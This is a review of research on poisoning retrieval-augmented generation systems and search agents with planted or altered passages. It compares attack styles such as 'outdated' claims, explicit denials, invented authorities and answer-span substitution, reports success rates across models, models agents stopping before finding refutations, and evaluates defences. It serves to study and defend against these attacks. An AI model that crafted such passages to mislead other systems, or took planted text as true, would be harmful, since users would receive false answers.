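In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted texts can far outnumber the true evidence. When they limited the attacker to one passage per question, *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box texts were still retrieved 99% of the time, but their success rate on Natural Questions was only 52% to 69%, depending on the reader.

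Their own attack, CorruptRAG, produces a passage that presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as recently confirmed. It succeeded for 85% to 97% of the same questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is rarely hard to find for a factual question.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared single-passage attacks on newer models, using only questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack. The paper's own attack uses a passage that names the true answer, denies it and gives a reason why other sources got it wrong. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions for the four attacks that contain no instructions to the model.

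| Reader | Plain assertion | Invented authorities | "Outdated" claim | Explicit denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% |

Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o in every column. GPT-5.5 resisted invented authorities and denials fairly well but accepted most claims that the true answer was out of date. This may be a side effect of useful behavior, since a model with old training data should accept corrections from newer documents.

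Across all three datasets and eight models, plain assertion succeeded for 25% to 73% of the questions. None of these attacks is an altered copy of a true passage, but plain assertion comes closest because it gives the false answer without discussing the true one. Its results are probably the best available guide to how current models would respond to a single altered copy, although a copy would also have the original's detail and style.

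Zhurekbay and colleagues also removed parts of their passages to test their effect. On Natural Questions, averaged over four models, the complete passage succeeded for 79.0% of the questions. Success fell to 58.5% without the denial, and to 70.8% when the passage called other sources mistaken without naming their answer. Mentioning the true answer can therefore help or hurt an attack. The model is more likely to disregard its own knowledge when the passage denies the true answer, but a careless mention, as in the acetate example, makes the model more likely to give that answer.

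The two studies report very different success rates for the "outdated" claim. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues report 85% for the version that a language model rewrites into ordinary prose, and Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%. Questions that the clean system already gets wrong are easier targets, and only Zhurekbay and colleagues excluded them. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the attack had succeeded on every excluded question, their overall rate would have reached 85% only if the clean system had answered fewer than 27% of the questions correctly. The question samples and the passages must also have differed, and a success rate from one study is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

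### When users word the question differently

In most of these attacks, the planted passage includes the exact question, so the attack may be less effective when users word the question differently. Several studies tested this by having a language model rephrase the questions after the passages were in place.

| Study and attack | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, five texts, Natural Questions | 97% | 87% |
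| Zou and colleagues, five texts, HotpotQA | 99% | 93% |
| Zou and colleagues, five texts, MS-MARCO | 91% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one plain assertion, Natural Questions | 69% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one "outdated" claim, Natural Questions | 95% | 90% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, one denial, Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% |

Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 12 percentage points. On MS-MARCO, the share of *PoisonedRAG*'s texts that the retriever returned fell from 89% to 70%, which accounts for much of the loss. On HotpotQA, the retriever still returned every text but the success rate fell, so the wording of the question must also affect the reader model a little.

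Rewording the requests had an even smaller effect in a test of systems that retrieve examples to help write software. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 79 of 85 cases with the original requests and 78 with reworded ones. The average similarity between request and planted file dropped from 0.772 to 0.724, but every planted file stayed in the top three results.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found much greater sensitivity. Earlier attacks, already weakened in a more realistic system, lost a further 40% to 50% of their effect when the question changed. The researchers trained a small language model to write planted passages and rewarded it for those that also worked with rephrased questions, and its passages lost only 7% of their effect.

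The main dataset in *Confundo* consists of questions about Harry Potter, and the system retrieved three passages rather than five. In a corpus about one fictional world, many passages mention the same people and places, so others may match a question almost as well as the planted passage, and a slight change in similarity may push it out of the top three. A general corpus may contain few other passages about the subject. This would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

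A language model's paraphrase is also an easy test because it keeps the full meaning of the question and usually the names. Real users leave things out, misspell them or ask about two things at once. An altered copy of a true passage should be less sensitive to these variations than a text built around one wording of the question.

### Other conditions that raise or lower success

Many systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, and a cut can separate the false answer from the words that get it retrieved. Hu and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, the best earlier attack succeeded for 54% of the Harry Potter questions. Passages from their model, which was trained to write text that still works after a cut, succeeded for 88%. These passages were about 31 words long, compared with 115 for the earlier attack.

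*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect of chunking, but it compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, both large enough to hold a whole planted paragraph. A system would split an altered copy of an article in nearly the same places as the original, so chunking should affect the two about equally.

Pereira and colleagues tested 432 combinations of settings, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They then used regression to estimate how much each setting changed the attack success rate when the others stayed the same. These were the largest effects:

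| Change | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reader: gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points |
| Retriever: graph-based instead of BM25 | −14.3 points |
| Retriever: dense instead of BM25 | −7.3 points |
| False passages in a second database too | +6.2 points |
| A second copy of the database | −4.4 points |

The choice of reader mattered most. Llama 4 Scout declined to answer more often but also gave the correct answer more often, by 8.8 points. A graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, also led to more refusals. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a false one by about nine percentage points.

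The results for the second database fit the earlier evidence about repeated facts. A clean duplicate of the database doubles the number of true passages and lowers the attacker's success, but adding the false passages to both databases more than cancels the benefit.

The advantage of dense retrievers may be specific to this kind of attack, because the planted passages repeated key terms from the question, which helps them rank highly under BM25. In the experiment by Yikang Pan and colleagues, restatements did far more damage with BM25 than with DPR, but for minimal revisions the gap was only six or seven percentage points. In the SQuAD experiment, where the false passages were altered copies, the dense retriever lost slightly more than BM25. Dense retrievers seem to protect much less against passages that read like the original than against passages that repeat the question's words.

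The strongest interaction in the regression was between dataset and retriever, so the average effects may not hold for a particular corpus. *RAG Safety* (2025), which attacked systems that search a graph of facts instead of passages, found that adding more than four false facts per target answer brought little further gain.

### What the attack success rate counts

Nearly all of these success rates come from string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the reply. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the results were usually close to human judgement. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, string matching gave a success rate of 97% and human judgement gave 92%. String matching wrongly counted a reply saying that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. It can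 also miss a success, as when the target answer was "2" and the reply said "two".

Agreement between string matching and a judge was much worse when Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted a single passage. They used Llama 3 8B as the reader and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the target answer. On HotpotQA, string matching counted 60 successes out of 100, while the judge counted 35 and was unsure about another nine. On Natural Questions, string matching counted 64 and the judge counted 42.

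The number of planted passages probably explains most of this difference. If a model reads only false passages, its reply usually gives only the false answer, so string matching works well. If it reads both true and false passages, it may mention both answers and choose the true one. Dahal and Xiong examined 20 HotpotQA replies in which the target answer appeared only after they had added a defence. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the answer while questioning or rejecting it.

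The single-passage success rates above are therefore probably too high, especially for passages that name both answers, since the reader is then more likely to discuss both. *ToxicRAG* avoids this problem by using the meaning of the reply to judge success.

An attack's success rate should also be compared with a baseline, because a reply can contain the target answer even when the corpus is clean. Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA figures imply that this happened in at least 13 of the 100 replies. Some HotpotQA questions offer two alternatives, and a correct reply may well name both.

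These rates are not directly comparable with a fall in exact match. Exact match falls whenever the system loses a correct answer, whatever replaces it, and the relative fall leaves out questions the system already got wrong. The attack success rate counts only cases where the system gives the target answer, but it usually covers all targeted questions, including those the system could never answer.

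A fall in exact match does not determine the attack success rate. Restatements reduced the DPR and FiD system's exact match from 49.73 to 30.53, a relative fall of 39%. The other 69.47% of its answers were wrong under exact match, and any share of them could have been the target answer, so the attack success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 69%. *PoisonedRAG*'s 97% attack success rate and the 53% fall in the SQuAD experiment therefore do not show that passages written by a language model are nearly twice as effective as altered copies.

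## Experiments with search agents

The readers in the experiments so far received all their passages from a single search, but a search agent can search again. If one page names a stadium, the agent can look for a second source and notice if it names a different one.

A search agent decides for itself when it has enough evidence, and a page that answers the question outright can look like enough. Agents often stop early even without an attack. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites an earlier finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. Extra searches also give an agent more chances to retrieve a fabricated passage.

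Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, compared the two approaches by asking models for shopping advice. They invented 154 product brands and added 770 pages promoting them to a corpus of about 72,000 real web pages. In one version, the model could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. In the other, it received the full text of the top results from one search and had to answer at once.

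Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, the two models tested on both versions, recommended fake brands less often when they could keep searching. This was also true for questions where the model saw a fake brand in both versions, so missing the planted pages does not fully explain the drop. However, the agents were not clearly better at recognising that the evidence was unreliable.

### Altered answers in a large web corpus

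*The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the agent experiment most similar to replacing an answer span. One of the attacks they tested, FactSwap, takes a true document from the agent's search results and replaces the answer with another entity of the same type. They compared it with AuthChain, which writes a new document for the question. The test used five models and 100 questions from each of three datasets, all of which require facts from several documents. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

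| Condition | Accuracy | Agent used the false document as evidence | Agent could not resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82% | – | – |
| Altered true document | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| Document written for the question | 41% | 51% | 5% |

The altered documents deceived Qwen-Turbo, the weakest model, on 24% to 27% of the questions, and the other four models on 2% to 9%. Documents written specifically for the question deceived the models 28% to 70% of the time. Freely written articles had shown no such advantage over light revisions in tests on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5 as the writer.

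Accuracy fell by 22% in relative terms, less than half the fall in the SQuAD experiment. One likely reason is that the agents searched FineWeb, a very large collection of web pages, where other pages probably repeated many of the true answers.

The altered documents led to more unresolved conflicts than the purpose-written ones, probably because they contradict the original so directly. If these conflicts also count as successes, the total for altered documents rises to about 21%.

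Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead. When Bi and colleagues turned reasoning on, Kimi-K3 recommended a fake brand in 38% of the cases where it saw one, down from 48%, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 34%, down from 50%.

### One false summary against two chains of records

Agents did much worse in *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 tasks in which the true answer takes several steps to work out. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a list of supplier codes with certificate dates and delivery records to identify the supplier, Brindle Components. A second chain of records, based on payment accounts and gate logs, leads to the same answer.

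The researchers ran each task twice. The second time, they added one document that stated a false answer outright, in this case a trade publication's review that named Orison Fabrication. The question and all the true records stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy, clean corpus | Accuracy, one false document added | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
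| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Conditional deference measures how often the false document replaced an answer that the agent would otherwise have got right:

conditional deference = |C ∩ D| / |C|

Conditional deference is the share of tasks solved with the clean corpus for which the agent gave the planted answer once the false document was present. It is an attack success rate that leaves out questions the agent could not answer anyway. In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers used for their further tests, the agent solved 81 tasks with the clean corpus and switched to the planted answer on 68 of them, or 84.0%.

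Qwen3-32B solved only about 13 tasks before the attack, so its small loss of accuracy does not show that it resisted well. Among the other models, accuracy on the clean corpus predicted resistance poorly. MiMo and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on the clean corpus, but MiMo lost nearly all of its accuracy under attack.

The attack also worked with a different agent program and a different retriever. In the program MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70% to 22%. When BM25 replaced the dense retriever, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks with the clean corpus and switched to the false answer on all 23. The apparent source of the false answer had some effect. Conditional deference was 54.3% for a hesitant, anonymous forum post, 84.0% for the trade review and 82.7% for an official audit report.

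These tasks differ from span replacement because no true document in *DRNOISE* states the answer outright. In span replacement, the altered paragraph competes with the original, which answers the question just as plainly.

In a further test closer to that situation, the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer. With the false document still present, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, and conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The 35.8% figure is a better guide to how an altered answer span might affect an agent. It may still be too low for an obscure fact, because the second chain of records also supported the true answer.

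The companies in the example are also fictional, so a model cannot fall back on what it learned in training, which can make a large difference. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) gave 12 search systems documents with controlled faults and found that the systems answered many HotpotQA questions correctly even when every document was false. But the researchers had asked for severe errors, which are probably easier to reject than a single plausible substitution.

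### Why agents gave the false answer

In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 retrieved both the false document and at least one true record in all 100 tasks with a false document. But it made fewer searches than it did without the false document, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records for only 16 tasks, down from 45. It had a complete chain for only 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer.

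These counts suggest that the false answer made the agent stop too soon, but they don't prove this for every task. The agent doesn't always need a complete chain, since GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean corpus with only 45 complete chains.

The researchers read three runs closely and found other mistakes besides stopping early. In one run, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had enough records to settle the question. In another, the question required a working battery, but the agent chose a company branch whose battery was under maintenance, even though it had retrieved a record giving the battery's status. In the third, it named a supplier that had delivered late, even though it had twice retrieved a record showing the late delivery. It made nine searches in that run, compared with five in the clean corpus. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs do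 not show how common each mistake is.

GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence. Given every record for a task, without having to search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly. With the false document added, it still answered 91 correctly and gave the planted answer for eight. Most of the damage therefore seems to depend on which records the agent finds before it stops searching.

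### A model of stopping before the refutation

The researchers also described early stopping mathematically. Suppose an agent has read the false answer and needs m more successful searches to find records that refute it. Before each search, it has a probability s of stopping and accepting the false answer. If every search succeeds and the agent always answers correctly once it has the refutation, then

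probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If s is 0.2, the agent continues four times out of five at each step. The risk still grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Searches required (m) | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |

The same agent could have perfect accuracy on a clean corpus, which contains no false answer to make it stop searching, so a high score there does not guarantee resistance to planted passages.

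In practice, some searches find nothing useful. If each search makes progress with probability p, and there is no limit on the number of searches, the probability of reaching the refutation is

[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]ᵐ

With s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 4, this is (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%. The risk of a false answer rises from 59% to 80%. Raising the search limit does not help an agent that has already stopped searching.

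An agent may also find the refutation and ignore it, as in the late-delivery case. If it finds the refutation with probability r and still gives the false answer in a fraction ε of those cases, the total risk is 1 − (1 − ε)r. In the example with four successful searches, r is 41%, so an ε of 0.1 would raise the risk from 59% to 63%.

These figures describe a worst case, because a real agent that stops early might refuse to answer or guess correctly. The researchers did not estimate s or p for any actual model.

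When a fabricated passage changes only the answer span, the agent may find both the original and the altered copy in its first search, but it then needs a third source to decide between them. In the model, m is the number of searches needed to find that source. If the fact appears in only one true passage, there may be no third source, in which case more searching won't help.

### Instructions to keep checking

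If agents stop too soon, telling them to verify their answers should help. In *DRNOISE*, when the false document was present, a general instruction to check the answer against the documents and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 69.1%.

Two instructions that were more specific worked much better. Both told the agent not to rely on a summary that states an answer, and to follow the underlying records if they disagree with it. Accuracy rose to 67% with one and 64% with the other, and conditional deference fell to about 20%.

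These instructions describe the exact weakness that the false documents exploit, so the results show how GPT-5.4 performs with a good hint, not how well it would resist an unfamiliar attack. The hint would also help little against an altered encyclopedia paragraph, because the true and false passages are the same kind of document and there may be no underlying records to check.

Bi and colleagues found that checking did not always change the outcome. With a cautious prompt, agents obtained independent evidence about a fake brand in about 17% of runs, up from about 2%. This share was nearly the same whether the planted pages simply praised the brand or added ratings, certificates and test reports, but agents recommended the brand in 28.6% of cases with the simplest pages and 38.6% with the most elaborate.

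### False conclusions in research reports

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested agents on longer tasks, in which they plan an investigation, search many times and write a report. The researchers used 100 tasks and two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They wrote documents that supported a specific false conclusion and counted an attack as successful only if the report endorsed that conclusion.

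| Misleading documents | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The first document caused nearly all the damage. The older readers' accuracy on SQuAD fell steadily as fabricated passages were added, but those passages were spread over many questions, so each addition could affect new ones. In the agent experiments, every document supported the same conclusion for the same task.

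Google's commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, responded more gradually, endorsing the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers could not add pages to its web search, so they supplied the documents as local sources. The system may treat local sources differently from pages it finds itself.

The rate depended much more on when an agent received the documents than on their rank in the search results. It was 40.5% when they arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived midway, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Moving them from the front to the back of the results lowered the rate only from 66.2% to 64.5%. An agent that sees a false claim early has time to find other evidence that displaces it, an advantage that a single-pass reader lacks.

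Appearance also had an effect. Documents styled as research papers produced false conclusions in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

The models could often recognise these falsehoods when asked to check them. Before including a document, the researchers required five models with web search to judge it false, and the agents later ran on three of those five. The agents therefore adopted claims that the same models had already rejected.

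Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist. A web search is unlikely to find a page denying an event that nobody else has reported, so these documents, like the false summaries in *DRNOISE*, often had no other source directly contradicting them.

### True documents that answer a different question

An altered copy closely resembles the question and also gives a false answer to it. To measure the damage from close resemblance alone, *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question. For example, one original question was how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. The added documents correctly gave the different total for 2001 to 2009.

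The experiments tested three models on four sets of 100 questions, with ten fabricated documents for each question. These documents competed with the ordinary search results for a place in the top ten. On average, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, from 50.3% to 44.4%. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for research tasks, on the XBench set.

Agents gave the answer to the neighbouring question in about 19% of runs on average, far more than the loss of accuracy would suggest. Many of these runs were on questions that the agent got wrong even without the added documents. The documents could also help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% on one set, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

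A document can therefore sometimes mislead an agent just by resembling the question, but this resemblance seems to account for only a small part of the damage from false documents. Ten true documents lowered accuracy by about 6 points, while one false document in *DRNOISE* lowered it by 66 to 88 points for the models that could do the tasks. These results come from different models and questions, so the gap is only a rough indication. A better test would give the same agent the same questions with either a false document or a true but misplaced one.

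The separation is also imperfect. The researchers checked 40 of the rewritten questions by hand and could confirm only 34 of the new answers as true. None of the 40 new answers correctly answered the original question.

On XBench, the added documents appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in only two. Gemini's accuracy fell by just 3.3 points. Instructing GPT-5 mini to compare each piece of evidence with the exact terms of the question reduced the rate of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only slightly, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

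### Lower rates for recommendations, and the newest models

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found lower rates in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, which tested whether planted pages could make 13 models recommend a particular product or service. The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. GPT-5.4-mini made the planted recommendation in only 0.8% of cases, although the larger GPT-5.4 adopted most of the false answers in *DRNOISE*.

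Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted false claims less often here than in the PopQA reading test, where it almost always accepted a false sentence when it had no other evidence. Here it could compare the planted search results with genuine ones, and a page that promotes a brand gives more reason for suspicion than one that states a birthplace or a date. The average also includes several weak attacks, such as text hidden in a page's code. The most elaborate attack, in which planted sources cited one another, succeeded in 37.2% of cases. Attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the planted claim, but repeating the same source did not raise the success rate.

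As of December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of planted answers on search agents that use the GPT-6 series, the Claude Fable 5 series or Gemini 4. The newest models with comparable results are probably those in the shopping study by Bi and colleagues. After seeing a fake brand, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it in 33% to 48% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 30% to 52%, depending on how elaborate the planted pages were.

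Newer models are better at ordinary searching. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests long web searches, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.8 for result quality and GPT-5.4 scored 54.2. GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer searches on average (9.5 compared with 11.2) but read more than twice as much text. Reading more could help an agent find a refutation before it answers. But MiMo and GPT-5.4 performed equally well on the clean tasks in *DRNOISE* and very differently once the false document was present, so better searching alone is weak evidence that the newest models would resist false documents.

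## Tests of defences

Most of the systems described so far had no protection against false passages. A defence can try to remove such passages before they reach the reader, search for evidence elsewhere, or limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. Most tests use texts written for the question, often with the *PoisonedRAG* method, and only a few use altered copies of true passages. Defences that do well in these tests may therefore not work as well against altered copies, which have fewer unusual features.

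### Training a detector

The detector that Pan and colleagues added to their system in 2021 is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model that they trained to tell true paragraphs from false ones. It gives each passage i a trust score Rᵢ, which the system combines with Sᵢ, the reader's confidence in its best answer from that passage:

Pᵢ = λSᵢ + (1 − λ)Rᵢ

The researchers set λ to 0.5, so that both scores count equally, and the system returns the answer with the highest Pᵢ. Suppose the reader assigns a confidence of 0.90 to Levi's Stadium and 0.92 to Bank of America Stadium. If the trust scores are 0.6 for the true passage and 0.4 for the copy, the totals are 0.75 and 0.66, and the system returns the true answer. If the detector gives both passages the same trust score, the system still returns the false answer.

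With 10,000 labelled training examples, the detector classified 80.57% of paragraphs correctly. When the reader had one true paragraph and four false versions of it, the detector raised exact match from 61.34 to 71.92. The score without false versions was 87.25, so the detector recovered about two fifths of the loss. With only 500 training examples, the relative gain in exact match was about 4% instead of 17%. An operator would therefore need a large collection of labelled false paragraphs from a similar attack, which is hard to get before the attack happens.

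The amount of editing also mattered. In the table, the reader has one true paragraph and one false version.

| False version | Text changed | Detector accuracy | EM without detector | EM with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19% | 72.86% | 72.02 | 78.92 |
| BART-FG, one edit per sentence | 25% | 78.04% | 81.40 | 85.26 |
| BART-FG, two edits per sentence | 38% | 84.17% | 78.85 | 85.95 |
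| BART-FG, three edits per sentence | 46% | 90.10% | 77.51 | 85.91 |

The detector did worst on the versions with the fewest changes, but even those changed far more text than a targeted attack needs to. Replacing "Levi's Stadium" with "Bank of America Stadium" changes only about 2% of the words in the Super Bowl paragraph. If the trend holds for smaller edits, such a copy would be very hard to detect, though the study did not test edits this small.

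A detector can check a passage for unnatural style, contradictions or claims it can identify as false. In a copy with one altered span, nearly all the text is true and in the original author's style. The new stadium may contradict the surrounding text, but detecting this requires information about where the stadium is. Identifying the claim itself as false requires information about where the game took place, which would already answer the question.

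*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* reports a similar problem with detectors of machine-written text. It measures them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the percentage chance that a detector gives a random false passage a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The "familiar" detectors were trained on passages retrieved for 80% of the Natural Questions sample, and the test used passages for the other 20%. The "unfamiliar" detectors were trained on an existing collection of Wikipedia-style text written by GPT-3.

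| False passages | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting articles | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Minimal revisions of true passages | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Repeated restatements | 99.8 | 52.6 |

Minimal revisions were the hardest to detect in both tests. The detector performed close to chance when its training data did not match the attack, and an operator will rarely know which model an attacker used.

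A high AUROC can also be misleading when false passages are rare. The corpus had 21 million passages, of which about 2,300 were revised. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine passages would produce about 210,000 false alarms. Screening only the retrieved passages would avoid most of these, but it would still sometimes remove true evidence.

These detectors learned to recognise machine authorship rather than falsehood, so they might flag a correct passage written by a language model and miss one that a person had made false by changing a single date.

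### Looking for signs of manipulation

Some filters need no examples of false passages because they look for features that attacks tend to produce. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors based on the retrieval scores of the top five passages. One measured the gap between scores and another their spread. The researchers set the thresholds on clean questions, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%, and the system refused to answer when a detector's measurement crossed its threshold.

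With one planted passage per question, each of the two detectors caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, they caught 32 and 36 of 64. With five planted passages, they caught none of the 96 such replies on HotpotQA and one of 92 on Natural Questions. A planted text that includes the question tends to score far above genuine passages, but when all five passages are planted, none scores far above the others.

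Even a single altered copy should escape these detectors. In the BM25 example, the copy's score differed from the original's by at most 0.24%, so it creates no unusual gap. When a detector does catch a copy, the system gives no answer, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes filters that act on the retriever. RAGMask hides one piece of a retrieved document at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the question falls. If hiding a few words causes a large fall, it removes those words and ranks the document again. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, converts them to vectors separately and averages different combinations of the vectors, so a few manipulated fragments have less effect on the ranking.

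Their tests used documents that were irrelevant to the question until the attacker added something to get them retrieved. An altered copy needs no such addition because it ranks well for the same words as the original, so both methods should treat the two almost alike. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, have a related weakness, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found them effective against strings of optimised nonsense but not against readable attacks.

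TrustRAG looks for planted passages by their resemblance to one another. According to *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it groups the retrieved passages by similarity and treats groups of very similar ones as suspicious. It also checks how much their wording overlaps, to avoid discarding a clean passage that falls in the same group. It then compares the remaining information with the language model's own knowledge.

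When the fabricated passages are altered copies of a true one, the original also belongs to the suspicious group and overlaps with the copies as much as they overlap with one another. The filter could discard the true evidence along with the false, or keep both. The comparison with the model's knowledge might still lead to the correct answer, but only if the model already knows the fact.

### Searching for other evidence

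If the corpus states a fact in several places, a system can look for a passage that the attacker did not copy or alter. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 generate roughly ten new questions for each original, with the same answer but very different wording. For example, a question about where Barack Obama was born would normally retrieve passages from his Wikipedia page, but a differently worded question might retrieve the page about his mother, Ann Dunham, which also gives the answer.

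The system retrieves 100 passages for each new question and answers the original question from each set. To choose among the resulting answers, it counts how many different passages contain each one:

1. If more than five of the originally retrieved passages contain the original answer, the system keeps that answer.
2. Otherwise, it discards any new answer that does not appear in more than five of its own passages.
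3. It takes a majority vote among the new answers that remain.

The researchers simulated an attack by using Longpre and colleagues' entity substitution program to alter whole Wikipedia articles that the original search had returned. They tested only questions that the reader model had answered correctly before the attack, so its exact match score without an attack is 100 by definition. The table shows the results for FiD.

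| Articles altered | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, with defence | TriviaQA, no defence | TriviaQA, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 63.9 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 33.2 |

The defence improved accuracy at every level of attack but never fully restored it. The gain did not always come from the new passages. With one altered article on Natural Questions, a version that reused the originally retrieved passages scored 65.3, slightly more than the one with new passages. The new passages mattered more in heavier attacks, raising the score from 19.2 to 33.2 with 100 altered articles on TriviaQA.

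The rule for choosing an answer also mattered. On Natural Questions with one altered article, a plain majority vote over the new searches scored 49.4, no better than no defence.

Rewording the question works well against a targeted attack because the attacker has usually prepared for the most obvious evidence. One TriviaQA question was which river Ed Stafford was the first person to walk the length of. The altered page about Stafford named the "Panthers River", and the system repeated this. Rewording the question moved a page about his book *Walking the Amazon* to the top of the retrieved results, and the system gave the right river. To prevent this, an attacker would have to find and counter every page that states the fact.

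In one respect the simulation was harder for the defence than a targeted attack, because it replaced the true text in the altered articles, while an attacker who can only add passages leaves the original in place. But the original may not be enough, because the method works when a reworded question leads to a different source. If the reworded question still names Super Bowl 50 and asks about its location, it will probably retrieve both the original paragraph and the altered copy again. Pathmanathan and colleagues make the same objection, noting that a good retriever preserves a question's meaning across paraphrases.

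The defence fails when there is no other source, as with an obscure fact or a company's only record of a decision. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less effective for subjects that appear less often in the corpus. An attacker can also exploit the counting rule, because six altered copies with the same false answer will pass the threshold if the retriever returns them all.

### Searching once for each possible answer

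*ShieldRAG* makes the second search more specific. The system answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, then searches again for evidence about each possible answer. In the Super Bowl example, it would run one search mentioning Levi's Stadium and another mentioning Bank of America Stadium. It excludes the passages that suggested those answers, so the second search returns only new passages. A language model then removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with its own knowledge.

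Wei and colleagues tested the system with five planted passages per question, chosen at random from three types of attack. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the full system answered 77% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 60% when the system made one search based on a single answer, and to 64% when the second search could return passages from the first. In the latter case, the new evidence included a planted passage for 96% of the questions, compared with 58% in the full system.

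Excluding the earlier passages may be a disadvantage against altered copies. If the original paragraph is the only true source, the system excludes it along with the copies and finds nothing to confirm the right answer.

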